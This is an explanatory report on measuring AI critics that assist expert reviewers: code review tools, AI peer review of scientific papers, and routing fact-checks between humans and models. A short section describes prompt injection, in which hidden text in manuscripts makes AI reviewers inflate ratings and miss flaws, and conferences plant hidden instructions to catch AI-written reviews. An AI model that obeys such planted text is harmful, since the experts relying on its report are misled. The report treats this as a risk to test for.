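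An average over whole reviews can hide this. The assisted review in the earlier example took 38 minutes with 75% recall, or about 51 minutes per error. Adding the five flags raises the time to 58 minutes and recall to 90%, or about 64 minutes per error. That is still below the unaided expert's 80, so a trial that compared only the long critique with no critique would favour the long one. A trial should therefore also include a short version of the critique.

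In a security audit of a single system, with nothing else waiting for review, the extra flags may still be worth checking. At $150 an hour, 133 minutes of expert time costs about $333, which is cheap for finding a serious vulnerability but far too much for finding a misleading variable name.

### Code reviewers in production

By 2025 several companies were using AI critics to review real software changes every day. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the main code. An AI reviewer adds its flags as comments, and the programmer who wrote the change typically decides what to do about them.

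*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its programming system. Trębacz had also worked on the earlier CriticGPT, which, according to the paper, "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The Codex reviewer now automatically reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and in October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

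The main technical change was to let the Codex reviewer search the entire project and run code. Most earlier attempts showed the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks correct by itself may break something elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, project search and code execution helped the reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, whereas changing CriticGPT's length setting had reduced one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Further training on code review improved the results again.

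#### Why OpenAI preferred precision

OpenAI still had to choose how readily the reviewer should comment, and it accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers stop using a noisy tool, at which point its recall no longer matters. They express the value of showing a flag as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

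Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a flag takes 4 minutes and a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage through distraction and lost trust. If fixing the problem now would save an hour later, the flag is worth showing when it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. If the fix would save 8 minutes, the chance must exceed 69%. A fix that saves 3 minutes isn't worth flagging even when the critic is certain, because checking the flag takes longer than that. OpenAI's example of a problem too minor to flag is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

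The right threshold for raising a flag depends on the code, and OpenAI lets teams give the reviewer different instructions for different projects. It also uses separate settings for training and for human readers. When a critic's output goes straight into training a code-writing model, no person has to read the false alarms, so OpenAI tunes the critic to catch as much as possible. A critic whose flags go to scarce experts usually needs to raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more problems.

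The time it takes to check a flag is harder to estimate than the formula implies. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, and that they found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. More than once she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. If one of the five extra flags in the earlier calculation took an hour to check and the other four took four minutes each, the checking time per extra error would rise from 133 minutes to over 500. Experts who review AI output nearly always check work they didn't write, so times from programmers checking comments on their own code may underestimate how long these experts need.

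#### Making the AI check its own flags

Other companies have tried to reduce the checking people do by having AI do a first round. The system in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) runs several AI agents in parallel to look for bugs, tries to verify what they find, and ranks the remaining flags by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and a person still has to approve the change. Eight minutes of an expert's time costs $20 at $150 an hour, so a $20 review pays for itself if it saves the expert two four-minute checks or finds one bug that would have taken more than eight minutes to fix later.

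*Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the first production version of Bugbot, an AI code reviewer from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Bugbot read each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time. It grouped similar findings, discarded any that had turned up only once, and passed the rest to another model that looked for false alarms.

Repeated readings help separate real bugs from false alarms. Suppose each reading has a 50% chance of finding a real bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm. Keeping everything found in eight readings would catch the bug 99.6% of the time but would also show the false alarm 34% of the time. Requiring a flag to appear in at least two readings lowers these figures to about 96% and 6%. This calculation assumes that the readings make independent mistakes. A misunderstanding that the model repeats in every reading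 would still get through, which is a good reason to add a separate check afterwards.

Cursor made its largest gains when it replaced this fixed sequence with an agent that decides what to investigate and which tools to use. The company had needed to restrain its earlier models, but the agent was too cautious at first, so the company told it to pursue every suspicious pattern. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the average number of flags per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and the share that programmers fixed before merging rose from 52% to over 70%. The number of fixed flags per review therefore rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, while the number of unfixed flags stayed at about 0.2, although changes in Bugbot's customers over those months could account for part of the improvement.

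These reviewers often raise no flags. Bugbot averages less than one per review, and OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. CriticGPT's standard setting, by comparison, averaged four highlights per answer. Anthropic's reviewer adapts to the size of the change. It finds issues in 31% of changes under 50 lines (0.5 issues on average) and in 84% of those over 1,000 lines (7.5 on average). Checking 7.5 flags at four minutes each would take half an hour, on top of reading the change.

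#### What the acceptance figures measure

The companies report encouraging results, but they count different things.

| System | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | 52.7% | Comments that led the programmer to change the code |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Under 1% | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect |
| Cursor's Bugbot | Over 70% | Flags that an AI judge considered fixed when the change was merged |

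Anthropic's figure counts only the bad findings that engineers marked. An engineer who ignores one leaves no record, so the true share of false alarms could be much higher than 1%. Anthropic also says the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many errors the comments caught or how long people spent on them.

A programmer may change the code for reasons unrelated to a real bug, such as making a comment go away, or may put off fixing a real one. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, and argues that such rates need further validation before anyone treats them as evidence of repairs.

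Acceptance rates also depend on the type of comment. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a six-week trial of RevMate, an AI review assistant, in which 59 reviewers at two organisations saw about 1,600 generated comments. They accepted around 18% of the comments about refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) but only 5% of those about how the code functions. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by concentrating on easy refactoring suggestions, while the functional flags that people most need remain unreliable.

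Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that programmers fixed 78% of Bugbot's flags in public projects, compared with 63% for the nearest competitor and 45% for Codex. Cursor makes Bugbot, and it used an AI judge to decide which flags counted as fixed. A product that flags only obvious bugs would also do well on this measure, because missed bugs don't count against it. Zhao treats every unfixed flag as a false alarm, but Trębacz's experience shows that programmers can initially reject a correct one.

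Results on human-written code may overstate how well a critic will work for teams whose experts mainly review AI-written work. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. OpenAI considers these rates close enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code, but acknowledges that the two kinds of change may differ. In another test, reducing the reviewer's computing budget lowered its recall faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. That test used problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't measure how many bugs both reviewers missed.

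Builders can also make each flag easier to check. Earlier research summarised in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that programmers more often acted on comments that were concise, included a snippet of code, or came from a review they had requested. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some programmers complained about wordy comments, too many comments, repetition of points someone had already made, and important issues that the AI had missed.

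Those omissions limit how much of the experts' own searching a critic can replace. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with the 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested for them. ChatGPT made only 10% of the reviewers' suggestions. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful, so it would have been useful as a second reviewer. But a team that checked only its comments would have missed most of the improvements that people had suggested.

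## Testing a critic on specialist work: the evidence from scientific peer review

A critic's precision and recall on short programs are a poor guide to how well it will review a clinical trial or a physics paper. A programmer who doubts a critic's comment can often run the code, but nobody can rerun a three-year trial to check a comment about patient recruitment. Papers are also much longer, and whether a gap counts as a fault often depends on what specialists accept as normal. A team that wants to use a critic in a new field has to test it there.

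Scientific peer review is the best-measured case of AI critics working on specialist material. In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers in the same field to comment on a paper before publication. Some journals publish these comments, so researchers can compare an AI critic with experts on the same manuscript. The studies used papers submitted by researchers, not chatbot answers, so they don't test how well critics find the kinds of mistakes that AI models make.

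### Scientists grading individual comments

The most detailed comparison is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). It used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, across the physical, biological and health sciences. The main texts averaged about 8,800 words, and most papers came with supplementary files and code. For each paper, the researchers split up to three of the journal's own reviews into single criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the same early version of the manuscript. The models could open all the files, run code and search the web, and each could raise at most five criticisms.

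Forty-five scientists graded the resulting 2,960 comments. They ranged from PhD students to professors, and each graded only papers in a subfield they knew. The work took 469 hours, or roughly four hours each time a scientist graded a paper, which leaves room for a close reading. They answered up to three questions about each comment:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
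3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the comment give enough evidence for it?

They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The middle column below is calculated from the study's counts.

| Reviewer | Comments judged correct | Correct comments judged significant | Comments that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 94% | 53% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human | 86% | 38% | 29% |
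| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 83% | 66% | 51% |

The AI reviewers were wrong two to three times as often as the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct comments were more likely to be important. On the combined test in the last column, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by more than chance would explain. The other two models scored too close to the top-rated human to tell which was better.

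These percentages somewhat overstate how well the AI reviewers did. Their instructions were to raise only significant problems, while the human reviewers also mentioned typos and style. The AI reviewers were also limited to five comments, which should raise their score per comment because they could keep only their best points, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. In total, 544 comments from the top-rated human reviewers passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. An author who received only the GPT-5.2 review, instead of the top-rated human's, would have read fewer weak comments but also only about half as many good ones. The scientists could also easily tell which comments came from an AI, because those had a fixed layout with quoted evidence.

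The grading form offered only "Correct" and "Not Correct", with no option for a comment the scientist couldn't assess, and scientists were told to choose "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how often scientists were unable to assess a comment, or how many of the AI's apparent errors were claims too unclear or obscure to check. This matters because a comment that an expert can neither confirm nor dismiss may take more expert time than one that is plainly wrong.

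A second scientist graded 27 of the papers. The two agreed on whether a comment was correct 86% of the time, but they chose the same significance rating only 60% of the time, so one expert's significance ratings are an unreliable standard for judging a critic.

#### What only the human reviewers found

A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human reviewer, who raised 26%. All three AI reviewers together raised 46%. Of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests, one AI reviewer raised 36% and the three together raised 59%, so about four in ten of these criticisms appeared in none of the AI reviews.

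Three reviewers who each caught 36% independently would catch 74% between them. The models together caught 59%, which suggests that they tend to miss the same things, so adding a second or third model helps less than adding an independent reviewer would. GPT-5.4 decided which comments matched, because there were more than 65,000 pairs to compare. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set, and the researchers adjusted the results for its known error rates.

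Together, the AI reviewers commented on the parts of the papers that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but they often raised different objections. They also found problems that the human reviewers had missed. About a quarter of the AI comments matched no human comment, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

The scientists' written remarks help explain the AI's mistakes. Their most common complaint, in 54 of 260 remarks about weaknesses, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but replied that CERN keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. In another 37 remarks, the complaint was that the AI said a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 said that an air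 pollution study had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines on correcting it.

An evidence finder could help a reviewer dismiss the air pollution comment by showing the relevant lines. It wouldn't help with the CERN comment, which is accurate about the text and takes a particle physicist to dismiss. A critic that makes many errors like this uses up scarce expert time.

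The scientists most often praised the AI for checking statistics and reading code. One was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to rarely doing this because it would "consume a substantial amount of time." When the AI adds a check that experts tend to skip, the review becomes more thorough but not shorter.

#### More comments and newer models

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic version of the test, in which an AI model does the grading. When they let GPT-5.4 write up to fifteen comments per review instead of five, its average review grew from 3.6 comments to 7.4, and its recall of the best human criticisms rose from 27% to 42%. Precision stayed at about 95%, so the extra comments seem worth an expert's attention in this case. The AI grader agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with one another, but it was too lenient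 on technically detailed comments, so the true precision may be lower.

Under the five-comment limit, GPT-5.4 had higher precision than the older GPT-5.2 (94% against 89%) but lower recall (27% against 32%). An organisation that upgraded its critic without retesting could end up with a tool that misses more.

### AI reviews of 22,977 conference papers

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a much larger trial under real conditions. AAAI, a major AI conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting.

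The AI system examined each paper in five passes, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code when checking the evaluations and correctness, and search the literature when checking significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so the pilot didn't save any of their time.

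Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could then rate the reviews in a voluntary survey, knowing which ones came from the AI. The survey drew 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews. The authors knew their papers thoroughly but had a stake in the outcome. The reviewers had read the papers to judge them, while the senior members, who oversee batches of papers, may have read them less closely.

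Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to +2, the largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors were more favourable to the AI than committee members were.

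In the same survey, 49.4% of reviewers and senior members said the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6%, said it had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Perhaps the human reviews had already covered the decisive problems, or the AI's additional points were valid but too minor to affect the verdict.

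These answers are all opinions, so a respondent who believed a false alarm would have credited the AI with finding an error. The same caution applies to a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to another AI conference, ICML 2026. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 35% of them said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts.

Biswas and colleagues therefore also tested the system on planted errors. An AI model inserted 783 errors into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether each review had identified the error. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the errors about the work's significance. That fits the most common complaint in the survey's written answers, that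 the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

The pass devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, more than the finished review reported. The system had evidently detected some problems and then dropped them while assembling the review. A builder who tests only the final text would miss this loss, which may be easier to fix than a model's failure to detect an error.

### AI feedback on the reviewer's own comments

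An AI can also criticise the expert's review instead of the paper. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, another AI conference. The AI suggested ways to make reviewers' vague comments more specific and useful. According to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Other experts, who didn't know which reviewers had received AI feedback, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

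Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than the AAAI survey that AI can improve an expert's written review. But PCtipp does not indicate that the experts who rated the reviews had studied the papers. A reader can tell whether a comment is clear and specific without reading the paper, but not whether it is right, so the trial does not show whether the reviewers found more errors. Revising a review also takes extra work, so any time saved would have to come later, for example if authors or editors needed fewer rounds of clarification.

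### Planted errors in clinical trial reports

Brian and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well AI models find errors in clinical trial reports. They extended a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read three reports containing deliberate methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomising patients. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the human reviewers caught 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96%, and even the weakest of the 15 models caught more than half. On 58 trials published in 2026, the best result was 99%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

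Scoring relied on the planted errors instead of a judge's preference, but the gap between the models and the humans is hard to interpret. Nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped after finding one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model won't stop looking. The models also had access to guidance that didn't exist in 2008 on how to run trials.

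These figures also measure only recall. Even so, catching 96% is impressive and much better than the 64% in the AAAI test. The models were newer. Clinical trials also have unusually explicit standards that a critic can check one by one, so we shouldn't expect the same result in a field with looser conventions.

### The claim that AI reviews are now better

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) goes further than any of these studies. It compares 134 human reviews, on 124 papers, with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to comment on draft papers. Authors who use the service rate its reviews very highly. In one version, the AI worked from the manuscript and the instructions given to human reviewers. In another, it had a prompt written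 for the task and could search the web.

GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and three former journal editors judged ten randomly selected pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every comparison and the editors chose it in 87% of theirs, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 verdicts, which is a clear preference but covers only ten papers.

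The computational biologist Heng Li, in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), objects to both the AI judges and the editors. He cites an argument by Baumann and colleagues (2026) that AI models think alike, which would make GPT-5.5 a poor judge of Claude. King and Worthington had tried to guard against this by using models from different companies and by checking whether the result changed when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. More seriously, Li doubts that the editors could judge the scientific depth of the comments, since they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or an assigned reviewer would. A well-organised review full of plausible points could win such a comparison even if a specialist would dismiss half of it.

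King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found the opposite when they compared AI models with the best human reviewers. The later study used a newer Claude model and different papers, which may account for some of the difference. It may also matter that King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The comment on the CERN paper would pass that check, because the details were missing.

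Other comparisons conflict too. King and Worthington cite two. In the first, which covered 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the second, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria without knowing which were AI-written. King and Worthington don't say in their summary who judged the *BMJ Open* comparison or how closely the cardiology editors had read the manuscripts. Li describes a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

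Li concludes that AI reviews are generally not better when authors or reviewers are the judges. That is hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey, in which authors favoured the AI reviews on most criteria. He replies that AAAI didn't require its authors to answer the AI's comments one by one, as journals usually do. He has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and he points out that no study has measured how such reviews affect a normal journal process. A reviewer who submits that list saves time but makes more work for the author. Li accepts that authors may prefer whichever review means less work for them, so they aren't neutral judges either.

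Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but overclaimed, and says that a review by Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed and extended his own criticisms. "Overclaimed" seems right, because the study is good evidence that people and models comparing two reviews prefer the AI's, but not that the AI's comments are better science. Testing that would take judges who had worked through the papers, and the studies that used such judges found strengths on both sides. King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

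### Manuscripts that can fool the critic

An author who expects an AI reviewer can tailor a manuscript to influence it. *Invisible Text Injection* found that hidden text in medical manuscripts made models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the studies more highly and miss more of their flaws. It also found that rewording the models' instructions didn't fully solve the problem.

The organisers of ICML 2026 used the same weakness to enforce a ban on AI-written reviews. They hid text in the papers telling any AI that read them to use particular phrases, then looked for those phrases in the reviews. This caught about 2% of authors, who also had to serve as reviewers, and the conference rejected their papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. A critic that reads code comments or copied web pages could also encounter hidden instructions, and an expert who relied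 on its report of no problems would have no reason to suspect them.

### How to test a critic in a new field

The peer review studies suggest a procedure that an organisation could follow before giving a critic to its experts.

1. **Use the field's real work.** Choose recent documents of the kind the experts normally review, including long ones with attachments. Avoid any whose reviews are already public. The papers in Kim and colleagues' study dated back to 2020, so the models may have seen some of the published reviews in training, even though the researchers blocked the publishers' websites.
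2. **Get expert reviews first.** Ask at least two specialists to review each document without AI help. Human reviewers overlap so little that a single review is a poor list of what there is to find. Plant a few errors in copies of the documents, and hide instructions to the critic in a few others.
3. **Disguise the comments.** Split the human and AI reviews into single comments, put them all in the same layout, and mix them.
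4. **Have other specialists grade each comment.** They should read the document closely first. For each comment, they record whether it is correct, incorrect or impossible to assess, how much it matters, and how many minutes it took to check. Two people should grade importance independently.
5. **Keep the scores separate.** Report the share of comments that are correct, the share that are important, and the share of important problems that the critic missed. Count the missed planted errors separately.
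6. **Repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt.** A smaller sample may be enough to notice a drop in recall.

At the rate in Kim and colleagues' study, grading the comments on 20 papers once would take about 86 hours of expert time, or roughly $13,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the cost of the unaided reviews. Shorter documents would cost less to grade, and an organisation that reviews thousands of them could recover the expense quickly if the test kept it from adopting a bad critic.

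A single quality score would be easier to report but could lead to the wrong choice. Suppose each document has five important problems. One critic makes four comments, all correct, but only one identifies an important problem. Another makes eight comments, of which two are wrong and three identify important problems. If each comment takes five minutes to check, the expert spends 20 minutes per important problem found with the first critic and about 13 with the second. A score based only on precision would favor the first critic, even though the second makes better use of the expert's time.

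## Choosing which items reach a human and what the AI shows them

Even with a critic that passes such a test, the expert still has to review every document. Routing can eliminate some reviews entirely by sending people only the items the AI seems likely to get wrong. Whoever sets up the routing also has to decide how much of the AI's work to show those reviewers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used one set of fact-checking tasks to test both which items to send to a human and what the AI should show that person. The raters were online workers, not experts.

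### Fact-checking one sentence at a time

Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one stated that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. Three people with specific training in fact-checking judged every sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the answer key.

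The raters were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They completed a short tutorial and a quiz, then searched the web to judge each sentence. Experts would probably score higher, perhaps by a wider margin on hard sentences, so the accuracy figures and the best split of items between human and AI apply only to these raters. Most of the sentences could also be checked in a few minutes using public web pages, which isn't true of a treatment plan or a proof.

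The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave an overall verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

### Sending people the doubtful sentences

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with wrongly formatted output, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. With two possible verdicts, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence is 0.61.

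The routing rule was simple. At a confidence of 0.62 or lower, the human raters' majority verdict counted. Above that, the AI's verdict stood.

| Who judges | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Human raters, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI above 0.62 confidence, human majority for the rest | 89.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives the human majority 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which is still below the AI.)

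Only 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, fell at or below the threshold. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human answers for these sentences meant about 30 fewer errors, which accounts for the whole improvement in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People also did worse on them than on the full set, but routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further.

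In this first round, raters made about 25 judgements an hour and each sentence received about 5.5 of them. At that speed, people would need about 419 hours to judge every sentence and 61 hours to judge only the 280 routed to them, although hard sentences probably take longer than average. Routing took less rater time than having people judge everything, and it was more accurate. Compared with using the AI alone, it used about two hours of rater time for each error it removed.

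The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold and measured its accuracy on the same sentences, so, as they acknowledge, the 89.3% may be slightly too high. When they later collected new ratings of those sentences, the best thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72, which suggests that the choice didn't depend on one group of raters. The threshold still needs to be tested on new sentences.

The exact threshold made little difference to accuracy in that later round. Raising it from 0.62 to 0.7 increased accuracy from 90.3% to 90.4% but sent more sentences to people. At 0.75, people would have to judge 611 sentences, more than twice as many as at 0.62. An organisation that is short of reviewers should prefer the lowest threshold that gets most of the benefit.

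### What to put on the rater's screen

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had failed to settle. The raters were already more accurate than the AI on them, so it was far from obvious that the AI could help.

The AI's output had five parts that the researchers could show or hide:

- search results, with the AI's queries, links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the word-for-word quotes that the AI had selected from those results
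- reasoning, which listed the sentence's claims and explained whether the evidence supported each one
- the verdict
- the confidence, shown as a percentage and as low, medium or high

Eight groups of raters saw different combinations of these. A ninth saw a debate, with one complete fact-check for the sentence's accuracy and another against it. A tenth had no AI help. Each group had about 72 people, with no overlap, and each person judged about 36 sentences. The accuracy figures below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

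| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. (The 71.3% in the first row matches the majority-vote figure above only by coincidence.)

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate when the AI was right, but about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, because they over-relied on it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was too close to the unassisted group's to tell apart. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the display was harmless.

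When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence, with or without its reasoning, also did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did worse too, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. One plausible reason is that raters still had to reach their own conclusion. Another is that a fact-check with the wrong verdict can still contain good quotes, which may lead a rater to the right answer. Search results without the selected quotes had almost no effect on accuracy, so the AI's selection of quotes seems to have mattered.

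Raters who saw the debate were 64.9% accurate, the lowest of any display but not reliably below the unassisted 67.3%. This was a weak test of debate, because the team hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and the two fact-checks together were twice as long as any other display. Many raters may have ignored them.

#### Warnings and bonuses

The displays warned raters in several places that the AI could be misleading, and the tutorial told them to be critical of it, but raters still over-relied on it.

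Jain and colleagues also tried paying for accuracy. In separate groups, raters who got at least 80% of their judgements right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but barely changed overall accuracy. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

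These results support hiding the verdict more strongly than they support showing the evidence. The harm from reasoning and verdicts was large and appeared again among the raters with bonuses. The benefit of evidence was less certain. If none of the nine displays had any effect, at least one would still show a result that strong about a fifth of the time. Among raters with bonuses, those who saw evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

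#### The time each display added

Every display made raters slower. Search results alone added the most time, perhaps because raters read them carefully when they had nothing else, and showing evidence also added a lot. Showing the AI's confidence seemed to slow raters further. The paper gives these times only in a plot, without exact figures.

All the time saved in this study therefore came from routing. The displays could only improve the judgements that people still had to make, but that can be a good use of time. On the 280 sentences, an unassisted rater was right 6.8 percentage points more often than the AI, and a rater shown evidence was right 12.8 points more often. After subtracting new mistakes, evidence nearly doubled the number of AI errors each judgement removed. Showing evidence would therefore remove more errors per hour as long as each judgement took less than about 1.9 times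 as long as an unassisted one.

### What changed with practice

To combine routing with the best display, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. The majority vote of these raters was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the system with unassisted raters.

Evidence may not account for all of those two points. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas the new ratings came from a pool that included people who had taken part in earlier experiments. The team then ran a third round, again open to the whole pool, and by then many of those raters had practised on this task or on similar ones for other teams.

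| Third round | Accuracy after routing |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Individual unassisted raters now got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%. That improvement was slightly bigger than the one evidence had given the earlier raters. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display now clearly lowered individual accuracy on these sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

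Practice is the obvious explanation, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how much practice each rater got. More able raters may have been more likely to return. Some raters had also seen the AI's evidence in earlier rounds and may have learned from it how to search.

This is a reason to doubt that a display that helps beginners will also help experts. A physician who already knows where to look in a record may gain little from quotes the AI selected, and can still lose time reading them. But the raters in the third round were still crowd workers. Expert work also often involves much longer searches than checking one sentence, so having the AI find the right passage could save an expert more time than it saved these raters.

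### When a team beats its better member

AI help is usually compared with a person working alone. Routing raises the harder question of whether adding people improves on the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, addressed it by pooling 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants ranged from doctors to students and crowd workers.

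The results are in standard deviations, so that different measures of performance can go on one scale.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People with AI help usually did better than people working alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The benefit over people working alone may be overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people.

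The team's performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments with crowd workers, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

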